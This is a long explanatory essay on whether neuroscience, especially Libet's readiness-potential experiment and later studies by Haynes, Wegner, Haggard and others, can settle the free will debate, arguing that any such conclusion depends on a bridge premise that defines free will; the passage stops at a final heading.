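# Can Neuroscience Settle Free Will? Definitions, Experiments and the Limits of Testing

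## What is meant by free will, and what Libet measured

Free will usually means a significant kind of control that people have, or believe they have, over their choices and actions. Philosophers have argued about its nature and existence since Plato and Aristotle, for most of that time without experimental evidence. In 1983 the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and three colleagues in San Francisco published an experiment in which electrical activity in the brain began to build up before people reported any intention to move. Scientists and philosophers have disagreed ever since about whether that finding counts against free will. They disagree partly about what happens in the brain and partly about what "free will" means, because a measurement can bear on free will only under some definition of it.

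### Up to her, in what sense?

Suppose Ruth finds a wallet on a train, considers keeping the money, but hands the wallet in at the next station. Most people would say this was up to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives two common readings of "up to her". On the first, Ruth had the ability to do otherwise, so she could have kept the wallet. On the second, Ruth was the source of her action, as a person is the source of picking up a cup of coffee but not of her own heartbeat. Many philosophers think free will requires both. Others think one is enough but disagree about which.

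Both readings try to make the wider idea of control precise, though some writers list control as a separate condition. *Free Will and Neuroscience* (Lavazza, 2016) lists the ability to do otherwise, control over one's choices, and responsiveness to reasons. Someone who rolls a die to decide whom to marry fails the last condition, however many alternatives were open. Writers have not settled on one list, and the conditions on any list need further definition before anyone could test for them.

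What a person has to control also matters. Waller (2019), in *Recent Work on Agency, Freedom, and Responsibility*, separates control over bodily movements, control over the decision behind them, and control over the character and motives behind the decision. When Ruth holds out the wallet, her arm moves as she intends. It is harder to say whether she also controlled her decision, and harder still to say whether she had any control over becoming someone who is drawn to honesty.

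Philosophers care about this control largely because it is tied to moral responsibility. Waller gives the example of Jan, who crashes into a group of pedestrians, badly injuring one. If Jan had a seizure, blaming her would be inappropriate. If she was running to catch the start of a play and knew that she might knock someone over, blame seems right. The injury is the same in both cases, but she controlled her movements only in the second. Philosophers usually have in mind a demanding kind of responsibility called basic desert, in which a person deserves praise or blame simply for having done the thing, whatever good or harm the praise or blame would do. Some philosophers go further and define free will as whatever control a person needs to be responsible in this way.

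### Determinism and the positions around it

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If it is true, and the universe were restarted again and again from the same initial conditions with the same laws, Ruth would find the wallet, hesitate and hand it in every time. Determinism still allows that she might have acted differently if something earlier had been different, if the wallet had been fuller, say, or her day at work worse.

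People often confuse determinism with fatalism and predictability. Fatalism is the view that certain things will happen whatever anyone does, for example because the gods will it. Predictability concerns what someone could know in advance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* treats it as logically separate from determinism. A deterministic world could still be impossible for any finite observer to forecast, because in a chaotic system tiny differences in the starting point grow into large ones. And a friend who knows Ruth well may correctly predict that she will hand the wallet in, but that wouldn't show whether determinism is true.

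The philosopher Peter van Inwagen set out the worry about determinism in what is now called the Consequence Argument. If determinism is true, Ruth's act follows from the laws of nature and events long before her birth. Neither the laws nor those events are up to her, so what follows from them, including her act, is not up to her either. In a parallel argument, Ruth cannot be the ultimate source of her act if conditions that existed long before her already guaranteed it.

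Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Earlier compatibilists, including Thomas Hobbes, held that Ruth is free if she does what she wants and nothing stops her. They took "she could have done otherwise" to mean that she would have kept the wallet if she had wanted to, which can be true in a deterministic world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives a counterexample to this reading. Danielle has a condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father lets her choose between a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily takes the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, so on this reading she could have done otherwise. But she could not have wanted to, so she had no real alternative.

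Many later compatibilists therefore give a different account of free will. An influential version, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises, rests on reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons are different. For example, Ruth has this ability if she would have kept the wallet on discovering that it was her own. Determinism does not prevent a person from having this ability.

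Incompatibilism is the view that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. For an incompatibilist, Ruth acted freely only if both options were open to her with everything exactly as it was, including her mood, thoughts and brain state. It is not enough that she would have acted differently under other circumstances. Incompatibilists disagree about whether anyone has such freedom. Libertarianism (unrelated to the political doctrine) is the view that incompatibilism is true and people do have free will. A libertarian who thinks Ruth acted freely must therefore think that the past did not settle her decision. Free will sceptics accept incompatibilism and conclude that nobody has free will, some because they believe in determinism and others because they think that chance in the brain would give Ruth no more control than determinism would.

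### The readiness potential

The brain signal at the centre of the debate was known before Libet's experiment. In the spring of 1964, the neurologist Hans Helmut Kornhuber and his doctoral student Lüder Deecke had lunch in an inn garden in Freiburg and complained that brain research dealt only with passive responses to stimuli. They recall in *Readiness for Movement* (Kornhuber and Deecke, 1989) that they decided over that lunch to look for brain activity that precedes a voluntary movement.

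Brain activity that comes before a voluntary movement is hard to record because nobody knows beforehand when a person will choose to move, and the experimenter can detect only the movement itself. Kornhuber and Deecke therefore recorded everything on tape, then turned the tape over so that they could work backwards from each movement. The signal is also small. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up voltages through electrodes on the scalp, and this signal, some 10 to 15 millionths of a volt, disappears among larger fluctuations unrelated to the movement. The remedy is to align many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Unrelated fluctuations are as likely to go up as down, so they largely cancel out, and whatever regularly comes before a movement remains. One early curve, which World Neurology's *Experiments Into Readiness for Action* reproduces, is the average of recordings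 from 512 movements by one person.

After averaging, a slow negative drift in voltage remained over the motor areas, beginning one to two seconds before the movement. Kornhuber and Deecke named it the *Bereitschaftspotential*, or readiness potential. Because the curve emerges only from an average, it does not show when the drift began before any single movement.

### Libet's experiment

The readiness potential, a sign that the brain is preparing to move, begins a second or so before the movement. Libet (1999) later recalled that, on the traditional view of the will, the conscious intention to move should appear before the readiness potential or just as it begins. He thought it unlikely that the intention would come so long before such a slight movement, so he set out to measure when people become aware of it.

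Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, tested six college students, but the recordings from one were too poor to use. The student lay back in a lounge chair, facing a small round screen about two metres away. After a warning tone and a few seconds to relax, a spot of light began to travel clockwise around the edge of the screen, completing a turn every 2.56 seconds. The dial had the sixty divisions of a clock face, so each "second" on it lasted about 43 milliseconds. The student looked steadily at the centre, let the spot go round once, and then quickly flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand at any moment he or she liked. Electrodes on the forearm registered the start of muscle activity, which the experimenters took as time zero.

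The students were also told to "let the urge to act appear on its own at any time", without planning ahead. One group of three heard this instruction throughout, and the other only in its later sessions. All of them had agreed beforehand to make the movement, and *The performance of mind* points out that they only had to decide exactly when.

A few seconds after each movement, the student reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Libet and colleagues called this time W. They also offered "urge", "intention" and "decision" as words for the experience, and the students mostly settled on "wanting" or "urge". In some sessions the students read the spot's position off the dial, and in others they said whether the awareness had come before or after the spot reached the position where it finally stopped. Both methods gave similar values for W. Three of the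 five students said that a few of their movements had surprised them, with no urge beforehand.

Each series had 40 movements. The experimenters averaged the 40 EEG recordings to get one readiness potential and the 40 reports to get one W. They judged the onset of the potential by eye, with a second investigator checking, and also calculated the point after which 90 per cent of the area under the curve lay.

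People make errors when they match an event to the position of a moving spot, so the experiment included a correction. In separate series, the student made no movement. The experimenter delivered a faint pulse to the back of the hand at unpredictable moments, and the student reported where the spot was when they felt it. Comparing these reports with the true times showed that the students placed the pulse 47 milliseconds too early on average. Subtracting this error moves W from 204 milliseconds before the movement to about 150, which widens the gap between brain activity and reported awareness. One student erred in the other direction, so the correction narrows the gap for that student. The procedure assumes that people misdate an urge by about as much as they misdate a touch on the skin. Libet and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can check the timing of an urge directly.

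The averages depend on whether the students recalled any planning. All times are in milliseconds before the muscle became active, and W is uncorrected.

| Kind of series | Number of series | Onset of readiness potential | W | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some movements planned ahead | 12 | 1,025 | 233 | about 800 |
| All spontaneous, earlier onset | 20 | 535 | 192 | 343 |
| All spontaneous, later onset | 5 | 270 | 183 | 87 |

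Most later writers repeat rounded figures from the middle row, with the readiness potential beginning about 550 milliseconds before the movement and W coming about 200 milliseconds before it. Some writers give other figures because they combine the series differently. Frith and Haggard (2018), in *Volition and the Brain*, for instance, give an average onset of 635 milliseconds, with a range that covers both planned and spontaneous series. The small gap in the bottom row depends heavily on the method, since the area calculation puts it at 334 milliseconds. In all 37 series the averaged potential began before the average W, but Libet and colleagues could not compare the two trial by trial because they had no readable potential for single movements.

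Libet and his colleagues concluded that the brain usually begins to initiate a spontaneous voluntary act unconsciously, meaning before any awareness that the person can report. They thought a person might still consciously veto the movement in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds, and their results did not rule out conscious initiation of acts that follow deliberation. Later studies have often found the same order of events, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the effect apparently robust, but researchers still dispute what the readiness potential and W show.

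### From a measurement to a concept

An operational definition specifies what to measure and what result counts as the thing being present or absent. A nurse might define fever as a reading above 38 degrees from a thermometer under the tongue. Anyone can apply this definition, and two nurses will nearly always agree. But a healthy patient who has just drunk hot tea may give a reading of 39, even though the thermometer is working and the patient has no fever.

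Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. If a patient has just drunk tea, an oral thermometer reading may not be a valid measure of body temperature, but a nurse can fix this by waiting fifteen minutes. Problems with measuring intelligence are harder to fix. A vocabulary test can give the same person nearly the same score month after month and still underrate the intelligence of someone who grew up speaking another language. Psychologists can replace the test with a better one, but to explain why it is better they need some view of what intelligence is, and they do not all agree on that.

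Libet and colleagues called the clock report an "operational criterion" for the time of conscious intention and spent several pages defending its validity. They used the onset of the readiness potential to mark the start of the brain's preparation. They counted an act as freely voluntary if it arose from within the person, with little or no restriction on when to perform it, but they gave no operational definition of free will.

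Lavazza argues that brain activity in the laboratory may capture only part of the concept that people want to test. A court that asks whether a violent man could have done otherwise is not asking when a wrist movement began. Rigoni, Sammicheli and Sartori (2015) similarly object in *Looking for the right intention* that Libet's task concerned only when to act, while free will also concerns which action to take.

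Drawing a conclusion about free will from Libet's timings therefore requires a bridge premise, an assumption that links what he measured to free will. EEG recordings cannot provide this premise. One candidate is that an act is free only if a conscious intention sets off the brain activity that leads to it.

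## The case that the experiments count against free will

If a free act must begin with a conscious intention, Libet's timings look like evidence that his students did not move their wrists freely. The argument goes like this:

1. A person acts freely only if a conscious intention starts the act.
2. When Libet's students moved, brain activity started the movement before they had any conscious intention to move.
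3. So a conscious intention did not start the movement.
4. So the students did not move freely.

In *Neuroscientific Threat to Free Will as Non-Veridicality of Agentive Experience*, the philosopher Koji Ota (2020) presents a version of the argument with the further premise that if the movements in these experiments are not free, everyday actions are not free either. Without that premise, the argument applies only to movements in the laboratory.

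Premise 2 is empirical. It depends on when the readiness potential begins, when people become aware of wanting to move, and whether the readiness potential is the start of the movement, so new recordings could overturn it. Premise 1 is a bridge premise, which concerns what freedom requires and not what happens in anyone's brain. It would be just as plausible if the students had become aware of wanting to move a full second before the readiness potential began. Big Questions Online's *What Are the Implications of the Free Will Debate for Individuals* makes the same distinction, calling the requirement that free decisions be conscious a "theoretical premise".

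Some philosophers don't require a free act to begin consciously. In *Consciousness, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Caruso separates views that require conscious initiation from views that require only awareness of certain features of the act, such as the morally important ones. On the second kind of view, Ruth could hand in the wallet freely even if her decision began unconsciously, as long as she knew that the money belonged to someone else.

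The step from 2 to 3 also depends on what "start" means. Suppose the readiness potential leads to a conscious wish, and the wish leads to the movement. Ota reports that several philosophers think such a wish still counts as initiating the act, and that compatibilists would reject the demand that an initiator have no causes of its own. A defender of the argument must therefore hold either that the wish does nothing to produce the movement or that only the earliest cause counts as the start. Libet's timings cannot show that the wish does nothing, because the wish comes before the movement whether or not it helps produce it.

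### How much the scientists have claimed

In *Free Will*, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris wrote that moments before you are aware of what you will do next, "your brain has already determined what you will do" (quoted by the Society of Catholic Scientists). The neuroscientists Erman Misirlisoy and Patrick Haggard hold that neuroscience has rejected any causal role for conscious intention "qua consciousness", according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Moral Psychology, Volume 4*, which includes their commentary. On this view, an intention may help to cause an action, but its being conscious plays no part in causing the action.

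Misirlisoy and Haggard note that patients with parietal cortex damage or Tourette's syndrome report an intention to move only about 50 milliseconds before moving, compared with about 200 in healthy adults. They suggest that 50 milliseconds may be too late for the intention to have much effect. That is a reasonable worry about those patients, but it doesn't show that an intention 200 milliseconds before a movement has no effect in healthy adults.

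John-Dylan Haynes, a neuroscientist in Berlin, is often placed in the same camp, but his stated target is narrower. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, which he wrote with Soon, Brass and others, reported that brain activity can carry information about the outcome of a decision up to ten seconds before the person is aware of deciding. The philosopher Marcelo Fischborn quotes Haynes's later comment that the findings address "one specific intuition", that when we make a decision its outcome is free and not fully determined by brain activity. Fischborn objects that the findings do not refute even this. The predictions were right only about 60 per cent of the time, so the same brain activity often came before the opposite choice.

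Libet himself concluded that a free choice to act now could not initiate the act, "contrary to one widely held view", as he wrote in a 1992 passage that Ota quotes. But he did not think free will was an illusion. In 1999 he argued that anyone who calls it one should have "fairly direct evidence", and that nobody had any. He thought the almost universal experience of choosing freely was itself some evidence that conscious processes can affect the brain. This argument is in tension with his experiment, which he took to show that part of that experience, the feeling of consciously starting an act, is mistaken.

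The strong conclusion seems to have lost some support among neuroscientists. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will* (2025), the neuroscientists Aaron Schurger and Uri Maoz and the philosopher Adina Roskies write that many researchers now find the evidence dubious, including some who used to deny free will, but they don't name any of these researchers. The best-known recent denial of free will, the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky's book *Determined* (2023), discusses Libet, but Schurger and his coauthors say Sapolsky discounts the brain data and relies on other regularities, such as the effect of childhood adversity on later choices. The strong conclusion has lasted longer outside neuroscience. Against Professional Philosophy's *The Libet Myth* (2026) describes "the Libet refutation" as a persistent "philosophical urban legend".

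### Wegner's illusion

The psychologist Daniel Wegner's 2002 book *The Illusion of Conscious Will* is about the feeling of willing an action, though many readers took him to deny that conscious thoughts cause actions. Wegner argues in *The mind's best trick* that this feeling is an inference. People feel that they willed an action when a matching thought comes just before it and no other cause is obvious. Someone who thinks of turning on a light, flips the switch and sees the light come on will feel that they did it. They would feel the same if an unconscious process had caused both the thought and the movement.

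One of his experiments created the feeling of acting intentionally in people who had not acted. A participant and a second person, secretly working for the experimenter, shared a computer mouse that moved a cursor over pictures. On some trials the second person gently forced the cursor to a picture, say of a swan, while the participant heard the word "swan" through headphones. Participants tended to report that they had made the movement intentionally when they heard the word one or five seconds before it. The effect disappeared when they heard the word thirty seconds before the movement or one second after it.

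People can also cause a movement without knowing it. In the table-turning sessions of the 1850s, people sat with their hands on a light table and were amazed when it moved. Michael Faraday put force-measuring devices between their hands and the table and found that they were pushing it. Brain stimulation can also separate the sense of acting from the movement itself. *Remaking responsibility* (Fost and Coventry, 2013) describes operations on awake patients in which weak stimulation of the parietal lobe gave them an intention to move. Stronger stimulation convinced them that they had moved when they hadn't, and stimulation of the premotor cortex made them move without noticing.

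Wegner cites Libet's result as one more sign that the feeling of willing an act arises after the brain has set the act in motion. But he denies that this means conscious thought does not cause action ("It does not mean this at all") and leaves that question to further research. His evidence supports the weaker conclusion that the feeling of willing is a fallible guide to what caused an act. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias, in *When consciousness matters* (2002), considers a stronger reading, in which one brain system produces the action and a separate one produces the feeling of having willed it, and finds the evidence inconclusive. Cases in which the feeling is wrong are not enough to establish this reading, because the feeling may still usually be right, just as people sometimes see things that are not there but usually see a table because there is one in front of them.

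### Why holders think they need no philosopher's definition

Premise 1 looks like a definition of free will, but its defenders say they took it from ordinary belief. In a passage that Fischborn quotes, Misirlisoy and Haggard trace the "folk concept of free will" to the familiar experience of consciously deciding what to do and only then doing it. Fost and Coventry treat free will as a commonsense theory that the feeling of intending to do something is the immediate and sufficient cause of doing it. These writers think they can test what people believe about themselves and leave the definitions to others, just as a chemist can show that a tonic is a fraud by testing for the herbs on its label without settling what counts as medicine.

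The reply has some force, since a philosopher who defines free will as something else has not shown that the ordinary belief is true. But those who hold this view disagree about what ordinary people believe. Misirlisoy and Haggard say people believe that conscious decisions come first, while Haynes says they believe that brain activity does not fully determine the outcome. A conscious intention could start every act and still be fully determined by earlier brain activity, so evidence against one belief need not count against the other. Fost and Coventry's version, that the intention is sufficient for the act, is stronger than most people would need. Ruth may believe that her intention made her hold out the wallet without believing that it was sufficient, since her arm also had to work. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Nahmias accepts that ordinary intuitions give conscious processes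 some causal role in free action. That is a weaker belief than that they start the act, and only surveys can show which of these beliefs people hold.

Libet also appealed to ordinary belief. His 1983 paper did not define free will, but in 1999 he wrote that the experiments had used an operational definition "in accord with common views". A free act must have no external cue, and the person must feel that they wanted to do it and could control whether and when to do it. The students' movements were free by that definition, whatever the EEG showed. The results counted against free will because of a further assumption, the traditional view that conscious will comes before the brain activity that leads to the act.

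Ota tries to avoid the dispute by starting from experience. He argues that when people act, they feel that they are freely starting the act at that moment. If unconscious brain activity has already started it, that experience is inaccurate, whatever "free will" means. Ota concludes only that our actions are not freely willed in the way we experience them. A philosopher who thinks freedom does not require that experience to be accurate can agree with him.

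### Libet's veto

Libet looked for free will in the 150 milliseconds or so between the conscious wish to move and the movement. In the last 50 milliseconds, the motor cortex is activating nerve cells in the spinal cord, and the rest of the cortex can no longer stop the movement. That leaves about 100 milliseconds in which a person could consciously block the act or let it go ahead. Libet pictured urges "bubbling up" in the brain, with conscious will selecting which of them to act on. He thought this fit well with ethics, since most of the Ten Commandments tell people what not to do.

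Some of Libet's students reported urges that they had suppressed. He had no brain recordings of these cases, because the muscle signal triggered the recording and a suppressed movement produces no muscle signal. In a separate experiment, participants prepared to move at a set time and then held back in the last 100 to 200 milliseconds, and a large readiness potential still appeared. Libet took this to show that a person can cancel an act that the brain is already preparing. The philosopher Alfred Mele, whose criticism Fost and Coventry report, argues that these participants knew all along that they were not going to move, in which case they had no real intention to cancel.

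A more basic objection is that if a conscious wish to move emerges from earlier unconscious brain activity, a conscious decision to veto the movement presumably does too. Libet's own research strengthens this objection, because he had found that awareness takes about half a second of brain activity to develop. If so, the activity behind a veto 100 milliseconds before the movement would begin about 600 milliseconds before it. That is earlier than the average readiness potential starts, and well before the person is aware of the urge to move.

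The psychologist Max Velmans suggested that a veto with unconscious origins could still be the person's own free choice. Libet rejected this because people would then only become aware of choices they had not consciously controlled, and we do not blame people for actions they cannot consciously control, such as those during an epileptic seizure. He proposed instead that the veto is a control function, which differs from becoming aware of a wish. Unconscious processes might be needed for awareness of the veto, and might shape the factors behind it, without determining the decision to veto. Libet had no direct evidence for this and relied on the absence of evidence against it. A defender of conscious initiation could make the same argument about the decision to move.

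In *There Is No Free Won’t*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) used EEG recordings from 13 people to look for unconscious brain activity that precedes a decision to delay an action. On each trial, a coloured circle told the participant to press a key at once, to press it after the shortest possible delay, not to press it, or to choose freely between pressing at once and delaying. In the free-choice trials, brain activity linked to preparation was weaker shortly before the circle appeared if the participant went on to delay. The instructed trials showed no such difference. Because the participants did not yet know that they would have a choice, the researchers concluded that unconscious activity had influenced the later decision.

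This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against a veto that is independent of earlier brain activity. The sample was small, and in the free-choice trials alone, the difference was statistically significant in only one of three 50-millisecond windows. The researchers also counted the slower half of each person's free-choice presses as decisions to delay. Some of those presses may have been slow for other reasons, although the researchers argue that the gap of about 600 milliseconds was too large to be explained by lapses of attention. Delaying a key press is also different from cancelling it. Libet had already allowed that unconscious processes might influence a veto, so he could have accepted the result and still denied that those processes determine the decision.

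### Levy's regress

The philosopher Neil Levy, whom Ota lists among those who think an act can be free without a conscious start, rejects premise 1. He argues that nobody could meet its demand, whatever their brain was like. Suppose Ruth controls her decision to hand in the wallet only if she consciously initiates it. She must then first consciously decide to make that decision. But she must also control this earlier decision, so she needs another conscious decision before it, and so on without end. At some point a decision has to arise without her having consciously decided to make it.

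If Levy is right, Libet's experiment makes no difference. Anyone who thinks free will requires conscious initiation of every decision should deny free will on conceptual grounds, and could have done so before readiness potentials were recorded. Without that requirement, there is no longer a reason to find the readiness potential threatening simply because it comes first. Libet's defence of the veto has the same problem. He rejected Velmans's suggestion because a person has no conscious control over the unconscious processes behind a choice, but if Levy is right, nobody could consciously control every process behind a choice.

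A defender can avoid the regress by requiring a conscious intention to start the act, without requiring anything conscious to start the intention. Ruth's decision may then arise from unconscious processes, as long as the decision, once conscious, moves her arm. This version is coherent, and an experiment could count against it. But an experimenter would have to show that brain activity produces the movement without going through the conscious intention, and the order of events on Libet's clock cannot show that.

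## The argument that no experiment decides without a definition

Suppose an experimenter showed that brain activity moves a student's wrist without going through any conscious intention. People who think a free act must come from a conscious intention would conclude that the student had not moved freely. Others, who think a free act only has to respond to reasons, would ask, for example, whether the student would have kept still if moving had hurt someone. The two groups could agree about every recording and still disagree about whether the student moved freely. Della Grotta (2015), in *What do Neurosciences Talk About When They Talk About Free Will?*, argues that whether the experiments count as evidence against free will depends on which meaning of the term the experimenters have assumed.

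The argument behind this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A measurement bears on free will only through a bridge premise.
2. A bridge premise states something that free will requires, or something that is enough for it, so it is part of a definition of free will.
3. An experiment does not test its own bridge premise.
4. So no experiment decides whether people have free will unless someone supplies part of a definition that the experiment has not tested.

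Premise 1 is true of measurement in general. A reading of 39 degrees is evidence of fever only if fever raises the temperature under the tongue. Doctors agree on that link, so they can use thermometers to detect fever. The argument therefore does not show that free will is untestable. It matters only because people disagree about the bridge premises.

The words "part of" in premise 2 favour the sceptic, because an experimenter can show that a movement was not free by using just one condition that every free act must meet and that this movement failed. Showing that it was free requires a full set of conditions. So a defender of free will who demands a complete definition before looking at any evidence is asking for too much.

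But small changes in that condition can reverse the result. Mele (2013), in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, sets out a sceptical argument with the premise that an action is free only if a conscious decision or intention is among its causes. This premise is weaker than requiring a conscious intention to start the action, since a conscious wish can help cause a movement that unconscious activity began. Mele challenges the sceptic's generalisation from laboratory movements to all bodily actions, but not this premise.

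As for premise 3, new recordings could overturn Libet's account of the brain, but not the requirement that a free act start consciously. Philosophers usually test claims about what freedom requires with imagined cases. Della Grotta uses a type of case invented by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Donald is likely to vote for the Democrats, and would vote otherwise only if he thought about an American defeat in Iraq just before voting. Ms White, a party member, is ready to make him vote Democrat if the thought occurs to him. It never does, and he votes Democrat without her help. Many people judge that Donald voted freely although he could not have voted otherwise. If they are right, freedom does not require the ability to do otherwise. No recording of Donald's brain would show whether their judgment is correct.

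A bridge premise can be hard to notice when it seems obvious to the person using it. Buccella, Maoz and Mudrik (2024) give an example from vision research in *Towards an interdisciplinary 'science of the mind'*. The neurophysiologist Charles Sherrington found no evidence that nerve paths from matching points in the two eyes meet anywhere in the brain, so he concluded that the mind, and not the brain, combines the two images. Sherrington already believed that mind and body are different substances, and a scientist who did not would have kept looking for a physical mechanism. Buccella and colleagues think Libet's reasoning also depended on his prior beliefs. He trusted the EEG over his students' reports about when an intention forms, but appealed to what "everyone has experienced" when he defended the conscious veto.

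### One result, four definitions

The table below is based on a strong reading of Libet's result, in which unconscious brain activity started each movement and the student became aware of wanting to move about a third of a second later.

| What a free act requires | What the result implies | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious initiation: a conscious intention starts the act | The students did not move freely | Unconscious activity started the movement |
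| Reasons-responsiveness: the person can recognise reasons and act differently when the reasons are different | Nothing either way | The students had no reason to prefer one moment to another, so the task did not test this ability |
| Undetermined choice: the past and the laws of nature leave more than one option open | Nothing either way | Earlier activity can start an act without having made it inevitable |
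| Ultimate self-creation: the person created the character and motives behind the act | Nothing new | Nobody meets the requirement, whatever happens first in the brain |

The students were probably responsive to reasons in a broad sense. If a fire alarm had gone off, they would have stopped watching the spot and left. A result would count against their freedom on this definition only if it showed that they would have done the same thing whatever reasons they had.

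On the third definition, an average over 40 movements can show that a build-up usually preceded the movement, but not that the build-up had only one possible outcome. Even if it had only one, an earlier undetermined event might have caused the build-up. That would not satisfy libertarians who think the conscious decision itself must be undetermined, so before anyone can apply this definition, it has to specify which event must be undetermined.

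The fourth definition makes the experiment unnecessary, because it leads to a regress like Levy's. Ruth could have created the character that led her to hand in the wallet only by acting from an earlier character, which she would also have had to create, and so on back to before she was born.

The table does not show that the choice between definitions is arbitrary. Defining free will as having a pulse would make it easy to test for, but the result would persuade nobody that people have free will. The argument matters only if more than one definition is a serious candidate, and these four all have defenders or come from arguments that philosophers take seriously. Philosophers' own questions also depend on the definition. Derk Pereboom's *Free Will* lists several definitions and notes that any of them can be inserted into the question of whether free will is compatible with determinism. The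 philosopher Mark Balaguer, in an interview hosted by Cal State LA, suggests replacing "free will" with terms that have stipulated meanings, such as "libertarian-freedom" and "Hume-freedom".

In his 2014 book *Free*, Mele compares definitions of free will to grades of petrol, ranked by how much they require. A person has regular free will if they can make rational, informed decisions when nobody is unduly forcing them. Mid-grade free will also requires that more than one decision was open to them, given everything that had happened up to that moment. Premium free will adds a non-physical soul. Mele does not insist on one grade, but the grades show how two people can argue about free will while meaning different things by it. A scientist who finds no room for souls in the brain has a reason to deny premium free will, but that finding is not evidence against regular free will. Likewise, a philosopher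 who shows that people often make informed decisions has not shown that they have mid-grade free will.

### Definitions inside the experiments

Experimenters have to decide which acts to record, so they use a definition even if they never defend one. Libet's 1985 review gave a fuller version of the operational definition he recalled in 1999. It required that no external cue prompt the act, that the person feel free to start or not, and also that nothing outside the person directly control whether or when they acted.

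These conditions don't involve reasons, so someone who moves a finger for no reason can meet all three. Ruth might not meet the first, because she handed in the wallet after finding it on a train and then seeing the station office.

Della Grotta also finds an assumption of incompatibilism in Libet's work, since he wrote that free will would be illusory if natural laws fully determined people's consciously willed acts. She argues that this is why the timing troubled him, because anyone who expects decisions to depend on the brain should find it stranger if no brain activity came before them. Libet's statement supports her reading of him as an incompatibilist, but her explanation of his worry goes too far. A compatibilist can accept that every decision has causes in the brain and still think that a free act must have a conscious intention among its causes. It would then matter to the compatibilist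 whether the intention came in time to have an effect.

Patrick Haggard, who collaborated with Libet, later tried to build a better definition into an experiment. Big Questions Online's *Can Neuroscientists Measure Free Will?* reports a talk he gave in Cambridge in 2017. Participants watched still dots on a screen and, when the dots began to move, earned money by pressing a button to show their direction. The wait lasted from 2 to 200 seconds, and a bored participant could skip ahead for a much smaller reward. In separate blocks, participants skipped only when told to. Haggard said that the difference in brain activity between chosen and instructed skips "gives us our operational definition of volition".

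The EEG varied less from trial to trial before chosen skips than before instructed ones, which Haggard took as a sign that the brain goes through a fairly consistent process before a voluntary action. The variation was even lower when participants had only a limited number of skips, so that each one mattered more.

This improves on Libet's task because skipping saves time but gives up money, so participants have a reason for and against it. It is less clear what the lower variation measures. A participant who is about to skip by choice may already be preparing the movement, while one who is waiting for an instruction may not know it is coming. Preparation alone might then make the recordings more alike. Khalighinejad, Brann and colleagues recognised a similar problem. Their paper, *Dissociating Cognitive and Motoric Precursors of Human Self-Initiated Action*, reports two further experiments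 to test whether the effect belongs to an early stage of deliberation or a late stage of carrying out the movement.

Haggard concluded that there is a real process of volition in the brain but that the will "may not be free". The writer for Big Questions Online accepted the measurement but rejected this conclusion. Aristotle and modern virtue ethicists hold that a person's character can shape their impulses before any conscious deliberation, and that acting on a well-formed impulse can be part of acting freely. A person who has become honest over many years may hardly need to think before returning a wallet. Haggard and the writer disagree about what freedom requires, and lower EEG variation is consistent with both views.

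Schlosser (2014), in *The neuroscientific study of free will*, argues that the experimenters' operational definition does not capture free will and rests on a false division between internal and external causes. An act can have an external cause and still be the person's own response to it, as Ruth's decision shows. The wallet and the station office were external causes of what she did, and so, in a way, was the owner's likely distress, but they affected her because she noticed them and cared about them. If she had been insensitive to everything outside her, her behaviour would have been less free, or at least less sensible.

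Haggard could reply that to find out what choosing adds to a movement, he has to compare it with the same movement made without the choice, and that instructing people to move is a practical way to do this. He need not claim that every response to the outside world is unfree. This reply defends the method, but it means he has measured only the difference between starting an act oneself and starting it on instruction. Schlosser disputes whether that difference has anything to do with freedom.

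Schlosser sees no obvious obstacle to an operational definition that fits what philosophers mean. Brass, Furstenberg and Mele (2019), in *Why neuroscience does not disprove free will*, describe a practical difficulty. It is doubtful that people are choosing at all if they have a strong reason to take one option and little reason to take the other, but with no reasons they have nothing to decide. Brass and colleagues suggest giving both options some value while keeping the values close. EEG studies also need many repetitions, and people rarely make the same important decision that many times.

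Lieke Asma (2017) makes a similar objection to experiments on the veto, in a paper that shares its main title, *There Is No Free Won't*, with the study by Filevich, Kühn and Haggard. She argues that these experiments allow only spontaneous decisions not based on reasons, which makes it almost unavoidable to conclude that the brain "decides". Even if participants did deliberate or act for a reason, the researchers would not interpret it that way. Suppose a participant in Filevich, Kühn and Haggard's study delayed a key press because she had pressed at once on the last three free-choice trials and wanted to balance her choices. The data would show the delay and the weaker preparatory activity before it, but not her reason, and the researchers would count that activity as an unconscious influence on her choice.

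Asma's objection shows that the study could not have distinguished a person whose earlier thoughts led her to delay from a person whose brain happened to be less ready to move. If freedom is defined as reasons-responsiveness, that is the distinction that matters. The objection does not show that the participants had reasons, and most of them probably didn't have good ones. It also does not refute the EEG difference.

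Brass, Furstenberg and Mele also distinguish several things that Libet's students could report under the same name. They define a decision as the act of forming an intention when one is unsure what to do. People often intend to do something without having decided to do it. Joe intends to unlock his office door in the morning, but he was never unsure about it, so he had nothing to decide. Intentions can be about what to do now or later, and some are conditional, such as Joe's intention to flex his wrist as soon as he says "now" to himself.

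The last kind changes what Libet's result implies. When a student agrees to flex a wrist whenever the urge comes, the student consciously forms a conditional intention before the recording starts. If that intention sets up everything that follows, a conscious intention is among the causes of each movement, even if unconscious activity begins the movement itself. Brass and colleagues conclude that tasks like Libet's do not seriously challenge the common belief that our conscious decisions and intentions affect what we do. They say they are not addressing whether free will exists or which philosophical position is best. But they still need a bridge premise, because they measure Libet's result against the belief that conscious intentions have some effect. Someone who thinks each free movement needs its own conscious start could accept their whole account of the task and still keep the sceptical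 conclusion.

### Water, heat and free action

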